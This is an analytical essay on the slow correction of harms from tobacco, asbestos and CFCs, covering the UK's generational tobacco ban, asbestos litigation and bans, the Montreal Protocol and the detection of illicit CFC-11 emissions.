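The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on April 29, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it will be illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009. The legal age of sale will rise by a year every year, so by 2040 a buyer will have to be at least 31. The ban covers cigarettes, cigars, heated tobacco and cigarette papers, but it does not make smoking itself a crime. Adults can still buy vapes, which the government wants to keep available to people trying to quit. The UK government's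 *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) reports 5.3 million smokers and around 80,000 deaths from smoking each year.

The Act will work slowly because it leaves existing adult smokers alone. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future*, a statement by a British anti-smoking charity, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. This fall depends on shops continuing to obey the law and future governments keeping it. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but the next government repealed it before it took effect, according to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Od 1 stycznia urodzeni w 2009 r. i później nigdy legalnie nie*, a Polish news report.

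In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Peter Nixon (2026), who runs Philip Morris International's business in Britain and Ireland, calls the British law a step forward in regulating tobacco and nicotine. He may well mean it, but his company also sells nicotine pouches, which the generational ban does not cover. A tobacco company can support such a rule without having changed its aims.

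### Deception, addiction and demand

The companies survived this, and their shareholders did very well. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris shares returned nearly 20% a year from 1957 to 2003, more than those of any other surviving company in the original S&P 500. The return was that high partly because fear of lawsuits kept the shares cheap, so investors who reinvested their dividends could buy more of them. Still, the company stayed profitable through the four decades in which scientists, insiders and courts were proving the case against it.

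Deception can't explain all of that success. American smoking had already fallen to about 25% of adults by 1995, when lawyers and researchers were only starting to work through the leaked documents. More than half of the decline since 1965 therefore came before most people could have known how deliberate the deception was. In China, a state monopoly sells nearly all the cigarettes, and the government has its own reasons not to discourage smoking, since it collects the revenue. But private companies never ran a campaign like John W. Hill's there to reassure smokers, and about half of all men still smoke.

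Addiction can't explain everything either. British doctors, who read the evidence early and had less reason to trust advertisements, gave up cigarettes much faster than other men. They were just as capable of becoming addicted, though they may have found it easier to quit for other reasons.

The harm probably can't be divided into a share caused by doubt and a share caused by nicotine, because doubt mainly affects how many smokers try to quit, while nicotine affects how many succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of smokers try each year and 5% of those succeed, so that 1% of all smokers quit. After twenty years, about 82% would still smoke. That would fall to 67% if honest information doubled the number who tried, or if weaker nicotine doubled the success rate. If both happened, it would fall to 44%, a drop of 38 percentage points, compared with 30 points if the two separate drops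 were added together. This example shows why a company would want both to reassure its customers and to keep them addicted.

Deception also created some of the addiction. A teenager who believes the danger is unproven and quitting is easy may start smoking for reasons unrelated to nicotine, then continue ten years later mainly because of it. According to Michelle Mitchell of Cancer Research UK, three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started, so their purchases are weak evidence that they accepted the harm.

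Tobacco therefore supports the reassuring reading, because American smoking fell by about three-quarters without prohibition and despite determined resistance from a rich industry. It also supports the alarming reading in a way that leaded gasoline did not. After 1957, a lack of knowledge no longer held up correction, and many of the people who could have removed the remaining obstacle, from legislators to jurors, had the evidence. Even after they acted, addiction meant that a change in people's beliefs could take a generation to fully affect how much they smoked.

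## Asbestos and whether correction lasts and spreads

Like New Zealand's tobacco ban, several asbestos corrections failed or stalled. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931 but hardly enforced them. The United States banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a court threw out most of the ban two years later. About 70 countries have now banned asbestos, but others still mine more than a million tonnes of it a year. A correction may therefore not last, and other countries may not follow it.

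### Early warnings

The modern asbestos industry began in 1879, when companies started mining chrysotile, or white asbestos, at Thetford in Canada. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that the dust had proved harmful wherever it hung in the air in any quantity. This did not surprise her, because a government doctor had seen sharp, jagged particles in the dust under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency study of early warnings, that officials ignored such reports, though nobody had refuted them.

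Deane also saw why the danger would be hard to prove. Every unhealthy trade has some long-serving workers who seem to thrive on it, and only statistics on deaths can show how many of their workmates died. She had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect those statistics. When David Gee visited asbestos plants as a union safety adviser in the 1980s, workers likewise cited the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party as evidence that the work was safe.

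In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos carding room. The man said that of the ten people working there when he started, he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked his story. Murray understood that factories were now doing more to control dust, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, argues that historians who blame the inspectors rely on hindsight. Asbestos took up less than six lines of the inspectors' 536-page report for 1899, and the British industry employed fewer than 4,000 people as late as 1921. This argument is a fair reply to the claim that the government fully understood the danger by 1900. But it does not explain why nobody investigated nine reported deaths in one room, which would have required no new science.

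The inspectors finally investigated in 1928, after a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker whose scarred lungs had no other obvious cause. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked every day with nearly pure asbestos dust. He found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that gradually stops them working, in 95 people, or 26%. The rates in Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930) rose steeply with length of service:

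| Years employed | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether warned that the overall figure of 26% was too high for the industry as a whole, because he had chosen long-serving workers. He applied the rates in the table to a more typical workforce, in which 62% of people had worked for less than five years, and got slightly less than 1 in 8. For someone planning a career in the trade, though, the 81% (which Gee and Greenberg give as 66%) is more relevant. Even 81% may be too low, since nearly everyone he examined was still well enough to work.

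### The rules of 1931 and the letters of 1935

A committee of two inspectors and three representatives of the manufacturers worked out the details of dust control. Merewether had written that factories must get dust below the level in the spinning rooms, where workers still fell ill, though more slowly. The committee set its standard at the dust level from one kind of spinning under good general conditions, and required no special measures where the air was no dustier.

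Bartrip finds no evidence that the companies were reluctant, and thinks everyone sincerely but mistakenly expected better ventilation to solve the problem. Even if that is true, the rules were weak. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who cut and fitted asbestos elsewhere. There were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

If the 1931 rules cut the harm materially, the lag from Deane's 1898 warning to the rule date is 33 years. If they did not, the rule date is 1969 at the earliest, when Britain replaced them, and the lag is at least 71 years. Even 1969 may be too early, because the epidemiologist Julian Peto later told an official inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the new limit.

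American companies could also read Merewether's findings, which appeared in an American medical journal at the same time, as David Ozonoff points out. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to write about asbestosis. Simpson told Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that giving the disease "the minimum of publicity" best served their interests.

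These letters prove that the two men wanted to keep the subject quiet, but not that they knew how deadly asbestos was. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* reconstructs a 1932 survey and finds dust disease in 327 workers, or 29%. Documents from the time suggest that the original researchers thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the disease caused by silica dust. Simpson and Brown may have thought so too, in which case publicity would have let independent doctors correct them.

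### Cancer and latency

In 1953 the British manufacturer Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, who researched smoking, to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. He found that people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the results, but Doll published them in 1955.

A South African doctor named Sleggs noticed a cluster of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, near the asbestos mines. He and the pathologist J. C. Wagner toured the area, asking families and workmates about the dead. They traced earlier contact with asbestos in all but two of 47 cases, and Wagner and his colleagues published the findings in 1960. Many of these people had never worked with asbestos, and some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause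 the disease.

Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, used trade union records to study insulation workers after a company refused to show him its own. Of 392 workers with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. The British rules had left out workers of this kind. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, so the evidence date for that cancer is 1964, 34 years after Merewether had settled the case on asbestosis.

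*Latency* is the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease. It averages about 40 years for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. This makes any recent safety improvement look better than it is, because the people working under the new conditions have not had time to fall ill. In 1955 only 24 years had passed since the British rules, so hardly anyone had spent 20 to 25 years working entirely under them. Ten years later, researchers studying the Rochdale factory suggested that the factory might have completely eliminated the special dangers of the work. Nobody could refute this quickly, and by the time the evidence arrived, dust levels would have fallen again and the company could make the same claim about the new level.

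Latency also means people keep dying long after a ban. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, but more than 2,000 people a year there still die of mesothelioma, mostly because of fibres they inhaled before 1980. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030.

### Correction by lawsuit

In the United States, lawsuits achieved much of what bans achieved elsewhere. Workers' compensation laws generally stopped employees from suing their own employers, but employees could still sue the companies that had made the products they handled. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, dates the modern litigation to *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case in which a court upheld an insulation worker's claim that manufacturers had failed to warn him. Lawyers obtained Simpson's letters in 1977,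 which made it much harder for companies to claim ignorance to a jury.

By August 1982 Johns-Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, faced about 16,500 lawsuits. It was still profitable, but it filed for bankruptcy because it expected many more claims. It later resumed normal business, and a trust funded by the company took over the claims. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, and dozens of other companies have since used it. The Manville trust soon ran short of money. In recent years it has paid only about 5% of the value it assigns to a claim, so a claim valued at $350,000 pays less than $18,000, although victims can often collect from several trusts.

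Litigation was a slow and wasteful way to compensate people sickened by asbestos. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, counted about 730,000 American claimants through the end of 2002 and estimated that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on the claims. About 42% of that money reached the claimants, and the rest went to legal fees and other costs on both sides.

Lawsuits were better at reducing the use of asbestos. American consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and had fallen by more than 90% by 1989, before any general ban. Workplace dust limits also contributed to the fall, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and the fear of being sued gave companies a reason to switch.

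The threat came too late to influence the managers of the 1930s, and a certain penalty might not have influenced them either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can save $1 by leaving a factory dusty and will have to pay $10 in damages forty years later. At an interest rate of 6%, it can cover that future bill by setting aside 97 cents today:

10 ÷ 1.06^40 ≈ 0.97.

A company that cares only about profit will not control the asbestos dust, and the managers who decide this will have retired before anyone sues. Bankruptcy lowers the expected bill further, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A former Johns-Manville director later argued that research, warnings and dust control would probably have saved the shareholders as well as many lives. He may be right, since the bill was ruinous, but nobody in 1935 could have known how large it would be.

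### A ban that a court struck down

In July 1989 the EPA ordered a phase-out of most asbestos products over about seven years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with an unreasonable risk. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency had not properly considered measures short of a ban.

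The judges also objected to the cost. On the figures before them, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life. That is a serious objection to banning those particular products, since the same money could probably have saved more people elsewhere. But asbestos can take forty years to kill, so thirteen years is a short period over which to judge it.

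Three days after the ruling, the A/C Pipe Producers Association's *Court of Appeals Reverses EPA's Ban on Asbestos-Cement Pipe* (1991) told pipe makers that they could keep manufacturing. In November the Fifth Circuit clarified that the ban survived only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the country when the EPA issued the rule. The setback over asbestos also weakened the control of other chemicals. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old act, which lawyers came to regard as a dead letter.

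Congress rewrote the act in 2016, 25 years after the ruling. It removed the least-burdensome test and told the EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering cost. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of raw asbestos still known to be imported. It was used mainly in gaskets, brakes and the diaphragms some chemical plants use to make chlorine, and the rule gives some users years to stop. In 2025 the EPA asked the court for time to reconsider the ban, a process that might have taken two and a half years, but dropped that plan in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

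The Fifth Circuit also heard challenges to the new rule from chemical industry groups, which said the ban went too far, and from a steelworkers' union and public health groups, which said it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Judge Engelhardt's opinion held that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, the concrete injury that entitles a party to sue. The union, for example, described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. The ban therefore remains in force, but the court has not ruled on whether it is lawful.

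Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, partly because the agency had exceeded its powers. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that this decision could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 one did. The EPA could also repeal its own asbestos ban, as it has done with climate rules.

The 2024 ban may still last, because few American companies now have much reason to fight it. The 1989 ban would have forced a change on companies that still sold asbestos products, and in 1991 the pipe makers had a business to protect. By 2024, lawsuits, dust limits and substitutes had already brought about most of that change. Olin, one of the few companies that have recently used asbestos to make chlorine, dropped its lawsuit against the ban in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile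 Asbestos Rule* reports that Olin has been working on other technologies, though it also wants a two-year extension.

Neither ban covers asbestos already in buildings. The EPA found in 2024 that disturbing this material poses an unreasonable risk, then missed its December 2025 deadline for proposing a rule. It now plans to propose one by June 2027, according to *EPA Delays Legacy Asbestos Rule Again, Seeks Industry Data* (Rodgers, 2026).

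### Countries that still use it

France banned asbestos in 1997, and Canada, then a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The best argument against a ban was that asbestos is useful and safe enough if employers control the dust. Murray (1990) takes a similar view in *Asbestos*. This may be reasonable for a sealed machine in a well-run factory, but it is much less convincing for a builder sawing through a roofing sheet. The WTO's appeal judges concluded in 2001 that nobody had shown controlled use to work for people such as builders and brake workers. They also held that a government may act on a respected minority opinion among scientists. Their ruling allowed other countries to ban asbestos but did not require them to. Canada eventually banned it in 2018.

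The US Geological Survey estimates that the world now produces about 1.2 to 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos a year. Russia mines roughly half of it, and Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine nearly all the rest. India is the largest importer, and most asbestos goes into cement building products. Brazil's supreme court ruled against asbestos in 2017, but a state law let a mine keep producing for export, much as companies sold lead additives abroad after bans at home. An international treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, could require exporters to get an importing country's informed consent. But its members add substances to its list only by consensus, and a few of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked chrysotile since 2006.

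The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. The National Law Review quotes a figure of about 40,000 deaths a year in the United States, even though the country now uses hardly any asbestos. Most of these deaths result from exposure decades ago, and some builders who handle asbestos today will die from it in the 2060s, so the current death toll is a poor measure of how dangerous current use is.

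Whether asbestos counts as corrected depends on the country and on whether "corrected" means that its use has ended or that the deaths have. World production has fallen by about three-quarters since its peak of around 4.8 million tonnes in 1977. It would not have fallen nearly as much if bans had only moved the trade from rich countries to poorer ones. This gives some support to the reassuring reading, since correction did spread despite opposition from exporters. But India still uses asbestos, and people in Britain still die from it even though its use there has stopped.

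Exposure can also continue in a country with a complete ban. Australia banned asbestos at the end of 2003. *From a 'magic mineral' to the stuff of nightmares* (Klebe, 2024) recounts that twenty years later, asbestos turned up in garden mulch at hundreds of places in Sydney and the rest of New South Wales, including schools and hospitals.

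## CFCs and the conditions for faster correction

Asbestos exporters can still veto an international rule they dislike, but no CFC producer managed anything similar. Every government in the world eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and factories have almost stopped making CFCs for sale. The first national rule on CFCs took effect four years after the first warning, compared with about fifty years for leaded gasoline.

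The CFC case is about the best support the reassuring reading could have, but how much it proves depends on why it went so well. Scientists and diplomats may have overcome a powerful industry, or the largest producer may have realized that it could earn more from substitutes, which the public happened to want too. If the success depended on that coincidence, it would tell us little about industries whose interests conflict with the public's.

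### Why CFCs accumulate

Thomas Midgley, who put lead into gasoline, also led the General Motors work that produced the first CFC refrigerant in 1928. It made refrigerators safer, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. DuPont sold CFCs as Freon, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and, above all, spray cans.

CFCs are safe to handle because they react with hardly anything, and for the same reason they stay in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would become of them and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them. They drift upwards until, 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, ultraviolet light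 breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃), the form of oxygen that shields the earth from much of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which at the time held about five years' worth of production. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air rises until

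amount in the air = yearly emissions × average lifetime.

Freezing CFC production doesn't stop CFCs from building up in the air. If they last 100 years, the air would eventually hold 100 years' worth of production, 20 times as much as in 1974, even if the industry never grew. Suppose the air holds 15 years' worth of emissions and 1% of that breaks down each year. This removes only 15% of what people add each year, so emissions must fall by 85% to stop the total from rising. EPA officials gave the same figure in 1986.

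In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland left out reactions on the surfaces of particles because they thought almost nothing was known about them. These reactions turned out to cause the worst damage. In the Antarctic winter, chlorine compounds react on icy clouds and turn into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they had no way to foresee the ozone hole.

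### From spray cans to a treaty

Americans used nearly half the world's CFCs in the 1970s, and shoppers reacted before the government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, said it would stop using CFC propellants. The EPA banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, and American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, but giving up CFC sprays was a small sacrifice.

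DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked politicians to wait two or three years while academics did industry-funded research, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 jobs. In a 1975 advertisement, DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead fifty years earlier. Weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone-depletion theory "utter nonsense", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. Yet DuPont also helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which the EPA used two years later to ban CFC sprays.

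In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organize an association of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The Alliance soon had little to oppose, because by 1983 the academy had cut its estimate to 2–4%, the public had lost interest, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Cigarette makers had to create most of the doubt about the harm from smoking, but in this period independent scientists were themselves unsure how much ozone CFCs would destroy.

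British scientists ended this lull in 1985 when they reported that springtime ozone over Halley, their Antarctic station, had fallen by about 40% since 1957. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) shows that the lowest satellite reading over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985. For two years scientists argued over whether chlorine or natural changes were responsible.

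Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before that argument was over. It required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements soon tied the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists NASA had assembled, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3% of its ozone. Its release is the best choice for the evidence date. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Within days of the report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

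In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, since rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and poorer ones objected to paying for a problem that others had caused. Governments later moved the rich countries' deadline forward to the end of 1995 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

| Place | Rule date | End date | Warning date (1974) to rule date | Evidence date (1988) to rule date | Warning date to end date |
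|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1978 | 1995 | 4 years | Rule came 10 years earlier | 21 years |
| World | 1989 | 2010 | 15 years | 1 year | 36 years |

The American lag of four years slightly understates the delay. The ban covered only sprays, and by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than cancelled the reduction. European companies, which faced no such ban, took market share from the Americans. Because CFCs spread around the whole planet, the 15 years before the treaty took effect in 1989 are a fairer measure. That is still less than a third of the delay over American gasoline.

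### Three explanations of the treaty

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, gives most of the credit for the CFC controls to science and diplomacy. *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) summarizes Benedick's account, in which atmospheric scientists, the EPA, the State Department and United Nations officials secured strict controls despite a reluctant White House. If he is right, the controls should have tightened as the evidence grew stronger, regardless of which companies lost out, and from 1988 onwards they roughly did.

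The explanation works less well for the years before the treaty. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, yet the British government opposed strict controls until after Montreal. Every government could read the same papers, so the science doesn't explain why they disagreed. Sunstein points instead to Britain's earnings from CFC exports and to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. Grundmann thinks the European Community gave up its resistance partly through luck, because West Germans had elected Greens to parliament for the first time.

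Sunstein's own explanation is that the United States led because the treaty was an extremely good bargain for Americans. In 1987 the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Sunstein relies on, reports EPA estimates for the United States alone:

| Who follows the treaty's limits | Benefits to the US, $ billions | Costs to the US, $ billions | Net benefit, $ billions |
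|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the United States | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The benefits are much too uncertain to justify four digits. They depend heavily on skin-cancer deaths through 2165, which officials estimated at more than five million, and on giving future lives nearly as much weight as present ones. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty, the United States would still have gained by acting alone, since 1,373 ÷ 50 is about 27. So the usual obstacle to such treaties, that each country would rather let others pay, was much smaller here. This fits the large cuts many countries made before the treaty required them.

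It does not explain the timing very well. The bargain was about as good in 1981 as in 1987, but the Reagan administration spent its first years avoiding new limits. Grundmann denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive and says the treaty came about despite Reagan's long resistance. In a 2008 comment on Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw also questions whether such analysis is reliable. The council's study probably helped settle the quarrel between the EPA and the budget office. By then, though, the United States had been asking for international controls for four years and DuPont had changed sides.

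Maxwell and Briscoe attribute that change to DuPont's commercial interests. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies had the skill to make them, and buyers would hardly notice the added cost. For a hypothetical $500 refrigerator containing $2 of CFCs, a tenfold price increase would add only $18.

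If this view is right, we would expect DuPont to have supported rules that created a market for substitutes and opposed rules that shrank it, and it did both. In September 1986, while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole, it supported international limits on CFCs, and in 1991 it encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. But it fought restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do. DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, and electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of buying DuPont's next solvent.

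DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998), *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, which rules out the popular account that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire. Smith also finds that DuPont's management stayed consistent while its strategy changed. This suggests that the managers had not acquired new values, and that a different strategy now served the same aims.

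### Whether the match was luck

The commercial explanation seems right about 1986, but DuPont's interest in substitutes depended on earlier public action. DuPont's chairman later admitted that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. They would sell only if regulation restricted CFCs. So DuPont dropped its research when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, and supported limits when the threat returned.

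The threat of domestic regulation was real, because the EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When the agency did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued and obtained a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production by 1986, according to the group's *Clean Air Warrior*. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced limits that their foreign rivals escaped. NRDC has reason to emphasize its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe independently report that DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted.

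DuPont's interests came to align with the public's partly because shoppers, Congress, regulators and litigants made CFCs a worse business and substitutes a better one. They were also lucky that DuPont's chemists had already identified promising replacements by the late 1970s. If the replacements had been impossible to make, or if a foreign rival had been better at making them, DuPont would have had much less reason to change sides.

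This was control by incentive, and like a pollution tax it did not change the company's aims. The Intercept (2018) reports that in May 2017 executives of Chemours, which DuPont had spun off two years earlier, met the head of the EPA to promote the company's newest coolants. Chemours also wanted help holding back more environmentally friendly alternatives.

### What the treaty prevented

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a computer model to estimate what would have happened to the atmosphere if ozone-depleting chemicals had not been controlled and their production had grown by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled at the northern latitudes where most Europeans and Americans live.

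Paul Young and colleagues added plants to a similar simulation in 2021, again assuming 3% growth. Stronger ultraviolet light stunted the plants, so by the end of the century plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. The carbon dioxide left in the air warmed the world by an extra 0.5 to 1 °C, on top of about 1.7 °C from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The plant estimate is less certain than the CFC estimate, because few experiments show how whole forests respond to so much ultraviolet light.

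Both studies probably overstate what the treaty achieved, because they assume that nobody would have reacted for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. Americans had given up spray cans because of a prediction alone. The studies are better evidence of how much damage a profitable and apparently harmless product could have done. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that it could also have been worse. If industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine, a catastrophic hole might have opened everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

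### How scientists caught the cheating

Governments report their own CFC production, but scientists can check the total by measuring how much is in the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,000 units of a CFC and 2% of it breaks down each year. With no new emissions, the amount should fall by 20 units that year. If it falls by only 12, somebody has released 8 units.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, and colleagues reported a discrepancy of this kind for CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Its decline had slowed by half since 2012, which implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, even though governments were reporting almost no production. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* reports that many clues pointed to China, where investigators found foam makers using the banned gas. In 2019 researchers used measurements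 from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its inspections. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase. The cheating had gone on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it, and most of it stopped within about a year of publication. Other governments learned from the monitoring where to apply pressure, although monitoring does not punish anyone. Nobody ever located the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world had no monitoring station close enough.

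A similar discrepancy now affects the greenhouse gas HFC-23. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, so an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 commits countries to an 80% cut in HFC consumption by 2047. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries' declared HFC-23 emissions do not match atmospheric measurements. Otherwise, the amendment seems to be working. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

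### A slow recovery

Because CFCs last so long, the ozone layer will take decades to recover, even though emissions have mostly stopped. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarizes their 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Relative to levels before the hole appeared, ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000.

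More recent estimates put the ozone layer's recovery somewhat later. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals from factories could delay it by up to a decade. The treaty lets factories use these chemicals as raw materials for other products. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

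The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong winds around the pole enlarged it. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. It reached 10.5 million square miles, so the fall in those chemicals had made it perhaps 10 to 15% smaller.

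Governments have also cut their contributions to the treaty's fund by 28%, from a record $965 million for 2024–2026 to $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Meanwhile, demand for cooling in poorer countries is still growing.

### What made CFCs easier to correct

Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could negotiate with nearly the whole industry at once. Concentration also made lobbying easier, so it did not always help the public. It helped with CFCs because the dominant company expected to profit from a change. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that conditions would be as favourable for climate policy.

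Comparison with leaded gasoline suggests that having few producers and available substitutes is not enough for faster correction. Lead additives met both conditions, but for decades hardly anyone independent of the industry measured the harm. By contrast, independent scientists had the instruments to measure both CFCs and the ozone loss, and DuPont could not veto what they published.

Asbestos had substitutes and abundant evidence of harm, but no treaty penalizes a country for continuing to sell it. The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, which made staying out more costly. The rule also addressed DuPont's fear that production would simply move to countries that had not signed. Nearly every country joined, so governments seldom had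 to use these penalties. It is therefore hard to tell how many countries joined because of them and how many would have joined anyway for the money in the fund.

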